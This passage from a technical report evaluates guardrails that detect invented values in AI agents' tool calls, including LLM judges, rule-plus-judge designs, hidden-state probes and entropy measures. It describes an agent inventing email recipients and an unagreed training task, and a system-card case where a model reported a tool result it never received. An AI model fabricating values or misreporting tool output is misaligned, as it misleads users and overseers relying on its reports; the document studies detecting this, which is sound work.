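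*Agent Tool Selection*, a prompt from the evaluation software company Arize, has the opposite default. It instructs the judge to "be strict" and to mark a choice incorrect unless it is clearly correct. The prompt covers only the choice of tool, but a developer could easily apply the same rule to arguments. A judge that followed each wording literally would treat Priya's calls as follows.

| Question to the judge | Sofia | Dana | Priority "normal" |
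|---|---|---|---|
| Does the value come from the history? (Strands) | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Is there a clear attacker pattern? (Tool-Guard) | Probably pass | Pass | Pass |
| Is the value clearly correct? (a strict default) | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Did the user ask for this recipient? | Flag | Flag | Not covered |

The last wording looks best for emails, but the judge then needs to know everything the user has asked for. Suppose Priya's firm has a standing instruction to copy the account director on certain emails, and the judge doesn't see it. If the instruction applies to 60 of 1,000 sound emails, the wording adds six percentage points to the false-positive rate. If another ten emails copy somebody by mistake, as with Dana, the judge catches all ten, but 60 of these 70 flags are false alarms. The Strands wording would pass all 70 emails. Showing the judge the standing instruction would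 prevent the false alarms while still letting it catch the ten mistakes.

Shi and colleagues reversed Tool-Guard's defaults with GPT-4o-mini and found that attacks still almost never succeeded. The defaults may still affect false alarms, because the researchers measured completed tasks rather than wrongly flagged calls, and an agent can plan again after a false alarm. With Tool-Guard's two checks but without its system for replanning, GPT-4o completed 56% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76% when it had no defence. Even a judge told to flag only clear cases may therefore stop a good deal of legitimate work, although the other check, which tests whether the tool suits the task, may account for part of the drop.

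*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a May paper on guardrails against dangerous actions such as deleting system files, gives a more direct measurement. With a short safety prompt, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged 7.5% of safe actions. Inside NeMo Guardrails, a framework built for chatbots, the same model flagged 96.2% of them. A developer told only that both guardrails use DeepSeek-V3 would not know that one of them was unusable. The wording was not the only difference, since the short prompt allowed four possible verdicts and the framework in effect allowed two, but rewording alone had a large effect in Kim and colleagues' tests on scientific references.

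The default also affects how many errors a judge overlooks. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the calls of five agents on 3,808 synthetic business workflows. The judges scored the choice of tools, the arguments, the order of calls and the coverage of the request, each as 0, 0.5 or 1. A program scored the same four aspects using a correct sequence of calls as the reference. Alignment is 100% minus the average gap between the judges' scores and the program's.

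When the judges had no correct sequence to compare with, the prompt told them to start from full marks. Starting from 0.5 instead raised alignment on hard requests by 5.6 points for the weakest agent, but by no more than 1 point for the three strongest. Starting from full marks presumably does the most harm when there are many errors to miss. Alignment reflects both missed errors and false alarms, so these figures don't give a false-positive rate.

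They don't measure invented values either, because the program compares the names of arguments, not their contents. If the correct email had only a `to` field, Priya's agent would lose half a mark for adding `cc`, whoever it copied in, but would lose nothing for putting Sofia in `to`.

### Models trained to judge

General-purpose models are slow and expensive judges. In the paired test, SPARC took 2.5 seconds per call with Llama 4 Maverick, a large general model. Two small models trained to score function calls, FORM-1.5B and FORM-3B, took 12 and 25 milliseconds but were less accurate, at 73% and 75% compared with SPARC's 88%.

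Granite Guardian, a family of IBM models, is probably the best-known trained judge that covers tool calls. It answers "yes" if a text meets a stated criterion, and one of its built-in criteria is hallucination in function calls. An unofficial copy of IBM's model card, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, lists a balanced accuracy of 0.79 for this criterion, up from 0.74, when the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. IBM's documentation page describes the criterion but gives no accuracy figure.

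A balanced accuracy of 0.79 means only that recall is 58 points above the false-positive rate, which fits very different detectors.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 0.79 | 38% |
| 79% | 21% | 0.79 | 7% |
| 95% | 37% | 0.79 | 5% |

The criterion also covers more than invented content, since it includes calls with "syntax or semantic errors". In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on video 456789123, and the agent puts the correct ID in a field called `video_id`. The tool expects `aweme_id`, so Granite Guardian flags the call, although the user supplied the value. A schema validator would catch this error in well under a millisecond. The rise from 0.74 to 0.79 could reflect better detection of invented values, of malformed calls, or both.

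The SPARC comparison also includes an older and smaller version, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, and lists its accuracy as 54%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing on paired calls. The listed true-positive and true-negative rates, 37.3% and 20.6%, would give an accuracy of 29%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The comparison therefore can't be used to choose between the two.

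Developers can also write their own criteria for Granite Guardian, for example "the email has a recipient the user did not ask for". IBM says custom criteria require testing. It suggests the main models for uses with moderate demands on cost and speed, such as monitoring and spot checks.

Training a model to judge one kind of output may not help it judge another. Verma and colleagues included Prometheus-2, a model trained to grade text, in their test of tool calls. Its alignment was 20 to 30 points below that of the six general-purpose judges, and it agreed with them about as often as expected by chance.

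### Visible values look correct

Controlled tests by Ma and colleagues suggest that judges tend to accept values they can see in their input and reject values they can't. In one example, the agent used a correct vehicle ID from an earlier tool result, but the judges' shortened history left that result out, and all four judges rejected the ID. When Ma and colleagues hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible, every judge's AUROC fell to chance or below.

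This habit favours Dana because her address is a visible wrong value, but it also counts against dates like 2026-12-04, which appear nowhere in the transcript. A larger judge doesn't solve the problem, as the gap remained when Ma and colleagues increased the judge's size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. Giving the judge the full history helped with values copied from earlier steps but not with derived values.

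Stating the expected value and the reason for it did help with derived values. In Priya's case, code could add the line "The Friday after 1 December 2026 is 4 December." This works only where the software can compute the answer. Letting the agent supply the explanation instead seems risky, because a judge that trusts its input might accept an invented justification along with the invented value.

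A full reference answer can make a judge worse. In Verma and colleagues' test, showing the correct sequence of calls lowered the alignment of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. Both models penalised sequences that did the same job in a different order. Verma and colleagues call this anchoring. To confirm it, they gave Gemini a reference from an unrelated task, and its alignment on medium and hard requests was exactly the same as with the right reference. But a judge that followed the reference should have done much worse with a wrong one, so the result fits better with Gemini becoming harsher whenever the prompt contained any reference.

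### More reasoning and more judges

Two popular remedies made almost no difference in that study. Having the judge reason before answering changed alignment by an average of 0.1 points over 24 comparisons, all with the same judge, QwQ-32B. Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, changed alignment by at most 0.6 points. Replacing a free-form prompt with a detailed scoring rubric raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and agent. For another pairing, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

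Combining judges did not help much either. On hard requests without a reference, all six judges averaged between 78% and 80% alignment, although they ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to large commercial systems. A jury of all six reached 79.5%. Voting cancels random mistakes, but these judges made many of the same mistakes. Running a single judge several times, as Strands suggests, also can't remove the mistakes that judge makes consistently.

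Some of the similarity between judges may come from the instruction to start from full marks. A judge that gave full marks to everything would have an alignment equal to the agent's own average score, whichever model was judging. Pairs of judges gave the same score 92.6% of the time without a reference and 79.1% with one, which Verma and colleagues also attribute to the prompt. Agreement between two judges therefore doesn't show that they are right. When judges differed, at least 94% of the disagreements involved the middle score of 0.5, which is an argument for asking yes-or-no questions.

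### Favouring its own output and inventing evidence

Researchers have often found that models rate their own text too generously, but there is little evidence on whether they do the same with tool calls. Verma and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as both agent and judge, and report a self-bias of 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the order of calls, compared with 0.008 or less elsewhere. They noticed this only after the fact, in a hosted version of the model that nobody can rerun, and it concerns the order of calls rather than the values in them. Using a judge from a different developer is a simple precaution, but the jury's results suggest that models from different developers still miss some of the same errors.

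A judge can also invent its evidence, for instance by claiming that Priya mentioned Dana in the transcript. No one seems to have published how often judges of tool calls do this. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, offers a promising remedy. It uses seven prompts, each limited to one family of errors, and requires the judge to return the passage in the agent's log responsible for each flag. Ordinary code could then check that the passage exists.

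This makes false alarms easier to expose but doesn't help with misses, because a judge that passes a call has no passage to cite. To expose misses, the judge would have to quote support for every value it accepts. Even then, it could accept Dana as a recipient by accurately quoting the contact list. The prompt would have to ask for the words in the request that call for each recipient, and the request contains none for Dana.

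### Rules first, then a judge

The two *AgentTrust* papers report the most complete tests of rules combined with a judge. Both concern dangerous actions rather than invented content, so their rates don't apply to Priya's emails, but their design questions do.

In the May version, the system first checks each action against 170 rules. If they block it, the decision stands. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3 gives a verdict, and the system adopts the more severe of the two. A second paper called *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), published in June, lets the judge raise the severity only when its stated confidence is above a threshold. The table shows results for both arrangements on the same two benchmarks. A false positive is a safe action that gets anything other than "allow", including a warning. A miss is a dangerous action that gets "allow" or "warn".

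| Design | False positives, 300 cases | Misses, 300 cases | False positives, 630 cases | Misses, 630 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only (May) | 2.3% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| Judge reviews everything not blocked (May) | 9.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Only a confident judge can escalate (June) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

The percentages come from small counts. On the smaller benchmark, reviewing everything added nine false alarms among 133 safe actions and caught six more of the 129 dangerous ones. On the larger one, it added five false alarms and caught 21 more dangerous actions. The 2.1% in the last row is four out of 188. That count is compatible with a true rate from 0.8% to 5.3%.

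When the judge reviewed everything, overall accuracy on the smaller benchmark fell from 95.0% to 88.0%. Yang attributes this to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones in both benchmarks, but the larger benchmark has 188 safe actions and 344 dangerous ones. The counts suggest a different cause. The judge got 21 fewer cases right, and only nine of these were new false alarms on safe actions. At least 12 more must have been actions that called for a warning but received a more severe verdict. AgentTrust lets an action run after a warning, so some of these were probably needless blocks, which the false-positive rate doesn't count.

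Yang found that DeepSeek-V3 tended to escalate routine but unusual commands, such as copying files to a staging server, because it didn't know the project's policies. A confidence threshold can suppress these false alarms if the judge gives higher confidence ratings when it flags real problems. This can work even if the ratings are badly wrong as probabilities, as they were in Ravikumar's tests. Yang still had to set the threshold separately for each provider, and used a stricter one for GPT-5.5 than for the Claude models.

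The threshold may not be the only reason for the improvement between the papers. The June figures in the table come from Claude Opus 4.8 on the smaller benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the larger one, and both were much better judges than DeepSeek-V3 in Yang's tests. Results on both benchmarks also overstate how well the rules work, since Yang developed them on the smaller benchmark and added more after seeing what they missed on the larger one.

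On a third set of 189 new cases, the rules wrongly flagged 22.4% of safe actions and missed 52.9% of dangerous ones. Opus 4.8 alone wrongly flagged 1.7% and missed 4.6%. Sonnet 4.6 had no false positives, but the percentages imply only 58 safe actions, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 5%. Adding rules for cloud systems raised the rules' overall accuracy from 48% to 56% but didn't change it in three categories where safe and dangerous actions look alike. For example, an agent can use exactly the same command to read a stored password whether it is fixing a fault or stealing the password, and Dana's address presents the same difficulty.

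Combining the rules with a confident judge was worse than using the judge alone on this set, with an accuracy of about 78% against 85%. The reason is that a judge that can only escalate can't cancel a rule's false alarm. If the rules wrongly flag a share $F_r$ of sound calls, and the judge wrongly flags a share $F_j$ of those the rules pass, the combined rate is

$$F = F_r + (1-F_r)F_j$$

which is never lower than $F_r$. This arrangement suits rules that rarely raise false alarms, such as a schema check.

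For a tracing check, the judge should instead review only the values that the rule flags. The combined recall is then the product of the two recalls, and the combined false-positive rate is $F_r F_j$, where $F_j$ now applies to the sound values that the rule flagged. Tracing on ComplexFuncBench had a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 28%. If a judge with a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 8%, as in the more favourable reading of SPARC's paired test, reviewed those flags, the combination would have a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 2.3%. At a base rate of 2%, about 36% of flags would be right, up from 5% with tracing alone.

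That calculation assumes that the judge does as well on the flagged values as on others. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that it won't. A tracing check flags correct values when it can't find them in the history, and judges tend to reject those same values.

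## Tests of detectors that read the agent's internal signals

A judge and a tracing check both work from text, where an invented address can look just like a real one. But a language model's internal computation may differ between copying an address from a contact list and making one up. If so, a detector that reads this computation could identify an unsupported value even when the model's text sounds sure. In 2026 researchers tested several detectors based on this idea. Some are good at ranking calls by how likely they are to contain invented content, but if only 2% of calls contained any, most of the detectors' flags would still be false alarms.

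### Four signals

A language model processes text as tokens. Each of the model's layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The layer computes this state using attention weights, which set how much each earlier token affects it. The model then uses the last layer's hidden state to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

Token entropy measures how widely these probabilities spread. At each step $t$ of a tool call, software takes the probability $p_t(v)$ of every candidate token $v$, calculates

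$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

and averages the results over the call. If one token has a probability of 98% and another 2%, the entropy is 0.10. If each has 50%, it is 0.69. Perplexity and log-probability are close relatives that use only the probabilities of the tokens the model actually chose.

Semantic entropy compares several attempts at the same call. The model writes the call, say, ten times, and the software groups the versions that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy from each group's share. If all ten versions of Priya's training task have the due date 11 December, there is one group and the entropy is zero. Ten different dates would give an entropy of 2.30. The extra computation may not improve detection for tool calls. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight models on BFCL, the function-calling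 benchmark. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.72 on the combined tasks, compared with 0.76 for a score based on the token probabilities of a single call.

A linear probe learns from examples. Researchers collect calls labelled as sound or faulty and save the hidden state $z$ from one layer at one token, often the last token of the call. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

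$$P(\text{faulty}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

is high for the faulty calls and low for the sound ones. For a new call, the probe calculates the same weighted sum, which takes almost no time.

Attention-based measures treat a layer's attention weights as a network, in which tokens are the points and the weights are the strengths of the links. Software makes the links symmetric, averages them over the layer's parallel sets of weights, and reduces the network to a few numbers. One of these is smoothness:

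$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{\lambda_{\max}\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the link between tokens $i$ and $j$, the $x$ terms are their hidden states, and $\lambda_{\max}$ scales the result to between 0 and 1. Smoothness is high when strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states. The hope is that it falls when the model invents something.

### A classifier on the final layer

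*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, January 2026) tests a small neural network that reads hidden states from the agent's last layer. The network's input combines the state at the function name, the average state over the arguments, and the state at the closing bracket. The calls came from Glaive, a public set of tool-use conversations, and covered calculations for finance, health, shopping and similar subjects. The researchers removed the reference call from each conversation, had the model write its own, and labelled that call as hallucinated if the function name or any argument differed from the reference. This method counts a lucky guess as sound and may count an equivalent call in a different form as hallucinated.

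On GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier catches 53% of hallucinated calls, compared with 79% for two methods that run the agent several times and look for disagreement. The paper's main comparison gives the classifier's recall as 86%, but that figure is an average over sound and hallucinated calls. The table uses the paper's detailed results and adds the precision they would give if 2% of calls were hallucinated.

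| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 3% | 86% | about 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 18% | 71% | about 6% |
| Qwen 7B | 62% | 24% | 34% | about 5% |

On GPT-OSS and Llama, repeated sampling had higher recall than the classifier and 100% precision. On Qwen, it caught about 45% of hallucinations, fewer than the classifier, but nearly all its flags were right. The figures for repeated sampling aren't reliable either. On Llama, its published recall and accuracy would fit a test set with 24% hallucinated calls, but 43% of the calls in the classifier's data were hallucinated.

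Healy and colleagues describe keeping 20% of the 2,411 calls for testing, or about 482, yet the detailed results for GPT-OSS and Llama cover all 2,411. If those results include calls used to train the classifier, its real performance is worse than the table shows.

Probes did better in more recent work. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, collected 35,781 Glaive examples and trained linear probes on five models of about 8 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98, whereas Healy and colleagues got about 0.72 in a test on Qwen with the shopping data. The larger training set is a likely reason for the difference. The choice of layer may also matter. In a separate test on BFCL, Yeats and colleagues found that probes usually worked best in the middle to late layers, not the last one.

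The BFCL test also included 70-billion-parameter models, on which probes scored about 0.06 higher in AUROC than on smaller models. But to catch 90% of faulty calls, the probes also wrongly flagged an average of 34% of sound calls on the largest models and 50–60% on the 8-billion-parameter models. If 2% of calls were faulty, only about one flag in twenty would be correct even on the largest models. These rates are rough because each model was tested on only about 225 calls, of which roughly 25 were faulty on the largest models.

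### The 98.2% recall of *Spectral Guardrails*

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, February 2026) applied attention-based measures to 1,000 Glaive calls from each of three models. In the headline result, a single measure, smoothness in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls (98.2%). Noël takes this as evidence that hallucination is a "thermodynamic state change" in which the model's attention turns into noise.

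The measure's high recall comes from flagging about nine calls in ten. Its precision was 23.6%, which implies that it also flagged about 690 of the 783 sound calls. Flagging every call would give a precision of 21.7%, so smoothness at this threshold is almost no help in identifying hallucinated calls. The AUROC was 0.541, barely above chance.

Combinations of measures did much better:

| Model and data | Measures | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a 2% base rate |
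|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 1 | 98.2% | 88% | 23.6% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, general | 5 | 82.1% | 14% | 60.5% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finance | 3 | 86.1% | 32% | 81.0% | 5% |

Mistral's AUROC was 0.900. Precision was highest on finance, at 81.0%, but 61.3% of the finance calls were hallucinated, and the detector flagged about a third of the sound ones.

Noël also reports a setting for Llama that caught 22 of the 217 hallucinations with no false alarms. If the setting had been fixed in advance, zero false alarms in 783 calls without hallucinations would limit the true false-positive rate to about 0.4%. But with four measures in each of 32 layers, there are about 265 million possible sets of five, and some will produce no false alarms on a particular 1,000 calls by luck. The same concern applies less strongly to the AUROC of 0.900, which depends on all the calls and not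 just a few extreme ones. Testing the same five measures on new calls would show whether the results hold.

The method is "training free" in the sense that nobody trains a classifier, but it still needs 50 to 100 labelled calls to set the thresholds. Noël warns that the thresholds don't carry over to another model or a substantially different set of tools. If a firm's agents invent something in 2% of calls, a random sample of 100 calls would contain about two with invented content, which is too few to choose a threshold.

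### The Latent Critic

The Latent Critic, which Vijayvargiya and Lokesh presented in August, has the strongest results. It is the detector in the earlier example of 100,000 calls, and the only one of the three trained on labels for unsupported values. The labels come from the simulated user's record of supplied details. When the agent fills in an argument that the record marks 0, the software labels the call "ungrounded" and notes which argument it was.

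Two further checks correct these labels. If the value's exact text appears anywhere in the conversation, the software changes the label to "sound". A large language model then reviews the remaining flags to find values that the user implied. Like tracing a value to any source, the text rule can pass an invented value that appears in the conversation. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that 51% of the invented values in one test set appear somewhere in the context. A person corrected the labels in the test sets, but the critic probably still learns from the training labels to pass some such inventions.

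The critic itself is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the agent's model. It works as follows.

1. The agent writes its tool call as usual, with its own weights unchanged.
2. Meanwhile the adapted version of the model processes the same tokens, and the software ignores its output.
3. When the call is complete, the software adds a special marker.
4. The adapted model then writes a short verdict: "ok", "wrong_tool", or "ungrounded" followed by the name of the argument.

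Training counts only errors in the verdict, so the adapter never learns to write tool calls. In a standalone test, the critic added 58 milliseconds per call, compared with 884 milliseconds for a separate judge and over 12 seconds for semantic entropy with ten samples.

Naming the argument is useful when each field in a call has one value. The critic named exactly the right arguments in 84% of cases on Qwen3-4B, the main model in the tests. For Priya's email, though, the most specific output it could give is "ungrounded: to", which doesn't show whether the problem recipient is Elena, Marcus or Sofia.

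The first test used the same kind of scenarios as the training data, but with tools the critic had not seen. The second used scenarios from ToolAlpaca, a separate collection based on real-world software interfaces. Recall in the table comes from the first test. The external judge was another 4-billion-parameter model, trained on the same 16,000 examples to write the same verdicts.

| Detector on Qwen3-4B | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar | Recall at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
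|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 | 38.7% | 75.5% | 97.2% |
| External judge | 0.915 | 0.884 | 28.3% | 63.2% | 70.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 3.8% | 20.8% | 41.5% |
| Token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 | 1.9% | 17.0% | 21.7% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 | 4.7% | 13.2% | 32.1% |

The familiar test had 106 invented calls. At a 1% false-positive rate, the critic caught 41 of them, the judge 30 and the probe four. The 95% intervals are roughly 30–48% for the critic and 21–37% for the judge, but they don't include the uncertainty in the threshold, which depends on about two false alarms. The probe and entropy measures were tested on a slightly different and probably easier set, which left out the calls to wrong tools. For them, a 1% false-positive rate allowed only one false alarm among about 126 sound calls.

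In practice a developer would probably just use the critic's written verdicts. Calculating from the published precision and recall, these caught 90 of the 106 inventions and wrongly flagged about 11 of the other 197 calls, a false-positive rate of 5.6%. The judge's verdicts caught 62 inventions, with about ten false alarms. The critic's advantage is clearer here than at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 2% of calls contained inventions, about 24% of the critic's flags would be right, compared with about 19% of the judge's.

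The critic's recall at 1% false positives was almost unchanged on the unfamiliar tools, at 38.9%. But the researchers used the unfamiliar calls to set the threshold for that 1% rate. A team that kept the threshold from its old tools might get a quite different false-positive rate on new ones.

The results were weaker on a second model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B. The critic's AUROC was 0.926 on familiar tools and 0.649 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.903 and 0.630 for the judge. Both leads are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.03, so they are weak evidence that the critic is better. The probe scored 0.833 on familiar tools and 0.514, about chance, on unfamiliar ones. The critic was therefore clearly better than the judge only on the first model with familiar tools, and at best slightly better elsewhere.

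It is also debatable how much the critic relies on the agent's internal signals. The adapted model processes the whole conversation, so it could learn to compare the call with what the user said, as a judge does. The plain probe more directly tests whether the agent's own activity reflects missing support, and its AUROC of 0.782 suggests that the activity does so to some extent.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh present another experiment as causal evidence. They copied the internal state at the marker from a call with an invented value into the processing of a sound call, and the critic then answered "ungrounded" in 96% of cases. But the copying worked only in the later layers, where the critic may already have formed its verdict, so they may have only moved that verdict from one call to the other. Running the critic on calls written by a different agent would be a more informative test, because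 if it did just as well, it would be working as a judge.

### When the model is sure of its guess

Entropy measures how many continuations the model treats as plausible, not whether the source data support the one it chose. Once Priya's agent has written "sofia.marin@", the model is almost certain to continue with the client's domain, so the invented address contains many tokens with near-zero entropy. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that Qwen3-4B often wrote fabricated values with over 80% confidence and some supported ones with low confidence. Semantic entropy fails in the same way. If a user asks for power saving without choosing a mode and the agent picks "medium" in all ten samples, the samples form one group, and the score is as low as it would be if the user had specified "medium".

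Averaging makes this worse, because one very uncertain token barely changes the mean over a 100-token call. An email, on the other hand, can have high entropy simply because there are many good ways to phrase it.

Yet entropy does well in some studies. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compared token entropy with probes on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Without attacks, entropy had the higher AUROC on all three models.

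| Model | Token entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.799 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.736 | 0.695 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | 0.718 | 0.699 |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but entropy clearly wasn't useless.

Differences in labeling probably explain much of the conflict. Bhandari and Lingthep counted a call as faulty if it didn't match the correct one, whereas Vijayvargiya and Lokesh counted it as faulty if the user hadn't supplied a value. On a difficult task, a model may spread probability across several calls, which raises entropy. It can fill in a missing value with a common default without that uncertainty.

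The AgentDojo probes also had less training data than Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's probe, with about 1,000 calls across all three models compared with 16,000. And they read the hidden state just before the agent started writing the call, when there may be little to detect. In tests at different points in a call, the Latent Critic's average probability for "ungrounded" was 20% before the call, 16% after the tool's name, and 95% after the name of the field the agent was about to fill without support.

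Entropy's biggest practical problem may be that errors come with high entropy in some settings and low entropy in others. Noël found that perplexity had an AUROC of 0.79 on Mistral but 0.28 on Qwen 2.5 0.5B. An AUROC of 0.28 means that hallucinated calls usually had lower perplexity than sound ones, so reversing the score would give 0.72. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), which tests agents on reasoning tasks, the direction depended on the software around a single model. Many wrong runs had unusually low entropy in one setup, but wrong runs had higher entropy than correct ones in another. A developer who assumes that uncertainty means error could flag mostly the sound calls.

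### An email body nobody dictated

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh list the critic's flags on composed emails under "perceived errors" and suggest that the critic is more useful in practice than its measured accuracy indicates. This is reasonable under their definition. The user gave a topic but no text, so the record marks the email body as not supplied, and the critic flags it because its labels trained it to.

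For a guardrail on an office agent, flagging an email because the agent chose its wording is an error, since a person who asks for an email about something has asked the agent to choose the words. Suppose 30% of an agent's correct tool calls are such emails and the critic flags them all. Its false-positive rate is then at least 30%, whatever it was in the test. A better threshold wouldn't solve this, because the critic's high scores for these emails are consistent with its training labels.

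The critic's exemption for summaries doesn't help much, because "summarise the meeting for the client" and "email the client about the meeting" differ only slightly, and many users would expect the same result from both. The critic also gives a single verdict for the whole body, so it flags a harmless greeting in the same way as an invented promise to deliver on Friday. To check the claims and leave the wording to the agent, the critic would need training labels for individual claims.

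### A misreported tool result

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 examines a different kind of internal signal in a much larger model. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model invented a tool result, reporting that the tool had returned 491.

Anthropic's researchers looked at features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with a recognisable concept. They traced which features had influenced the model's answer and found two that supported different answers. One came from the tool's result and favoured 492. The other came from an answer the model had already worked out while reading the question, and the model gave that answer. The researchers concluded that the model had not intended to deceive when it misreported the result.

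After the model wrote 491, however, features associated with deception and false information became active. A separate model trained to describe internal states in words also described a deceptive response. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model recognised the discrepancy only after writing the number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced another method for turning internal activity into text. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, that method also indicated that the 491 came from the precomputed answer.

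The case suggests that a large model's internal activity can reflect a false report that its text presents as fact. It does not show that a detector could rely on this, because the researchers already knew about the misreport when they examined the features, and a single case gives neither recall nor a false-positive rate. To get those, they would have to count how often the same features are active in honest reports, including ordinary discussions of errors and fraud. A signal that appears after the false statement could help a guardrail that waits for the complete output, but not one that tries to stop the model mid-sentence. For this particular error, a line of code that compares the reported number with the tool's result would be enough.

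### Access, size and transfer

A team can use a probe, an attention measure or an adapter only if it has access to the model's internals. It has that access with an open model on its own servers, but generally not with a commercial model that it calls over the internet. The company that runs the model could offer such a check, as Anthropic's analysis of Opus suggests. Getting the internals of an open model can also take extra work. Yeats and colleagues generated calls with vLLM, a popular program for running models, which at the time gave access only to the last layer's hidden states, so they had to run each call through a second program to get the other layers' states.

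The models in the three main studies have between 0.5 and 20 billion parameters and make many errors that a stronger agent would rarely make. Yeats and colleagues got better results at 70 billion parameters, which is encouraging for larger models, but their probes partly detect malformed calls, which a schema check catches anyway. In the Glaive tests, probes did slightly worse when the only errors were wrong values in otherwise valid calls.

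Transfer between datasets is a more serious obstacle. When Yeats and colleagues trained a probe for wrong values on Glaive and tested it on BFCL, or the reverse, the AUROC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75. Further training of the agent can also matter. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, but probes on Hermes 3, a version of the same base model trained to use tools, had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.83. Some of that gap may be because the Llama model's errors were easier to detect, since 37% of its calls had an argument of the wrong type. A team that updates its agent or adds tools would still need to label new calls and measure the detector again. A judge or a rule can at least still run after the agent's model changes.

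## Human-annotated studies of invented action items and other free text

An email body or a task title is harder to check than a recipient, because one sentence can mix supported and invented parts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated patient records, an AI-written summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, but the reason was invented. According to the record, the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the blood test that could have shown worsening control hadn't been done yet.

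Researchers test detectors of invented free text, such as action items, against labels from people who have read both the text and its source. These annotators often disagree, and a detector's measured false-positive rate depends heavily on whose labels the researchers use.

### An action item in four parts

The training task that Priya's agent created makes four claims, and each needs its own check against the transcript.

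| Part | What the agent wrote | What the transcript contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Arrange training for warehouse staff | Elena says some training "would help one day" (line 3) | The topic is, arranging it isn't |
| Owner | Tom Reyes | Tom takes on the export file (line 2) and never mentions training | No |
| Deadline | 2026-12-11 | "One day" (line 3); the "Friday" in line 2 is for the file | No |
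| Was it agreed? | Implied by putting it in the tracker | Priya answers "It might" and ends the meeting (line 4) | No |

The last row matters most, and the tool has no field for it. Anyone who opened the tracker would assume the training had been agreed, even if the task had no owner or date. A task title is also an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so a checker first has to turn it into a statement, such as "someone at the meeting agreed to arrange training for the warehouse staff".

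Word matching cannot separate the invented task from the sound one here. Ignoring "for" and "to", three of the four words (75%) in the invented task, "Arrange training for warehouse staff", occur in the transcript, compared with four of six (67%) in the sound task, "Send corrected export file to Harbour Foods". Any threshold that passes the sound task therefore also passes the invented one. The sound task comes from a commitment Tom made ("I'll send you"), whereas the invented one comes from a remark that commits nobody ("would help one day").

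### Checking one claim at a time

Most methods for checking free text follow the same steps, whether the text is a meeting summary or a medical note.

1. Split the text into claims that can each be right or wrong separately.
2. For each claim, find the passages in the source that bear on it.
3. Decide whether those passages support the claim, using either an LLM judge or an entailment classifier, a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.
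4. Flag the claims without support.

Each step can go wrong. A claim split too finely loses its meaning, as "he will send it by Friday" does without the sentence before it. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a system, FRAME, that extracts each claim from a transcript with the minimum context needed to understand it, then writes a meeting summary from these claims. Its extraction prompt excludes hedged statements like "Maybe we should...", so it would probably remove Elena's remark about training before it could become a task. In a check of 150 extracted claims, only eight needed revision.

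Extracting facts first doesn't always help, though. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors labeled notes that a language model wrote from medical consultations. They found 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes when the model extracted facts before writing, compared with four when it wrote directly from a structured prompt.

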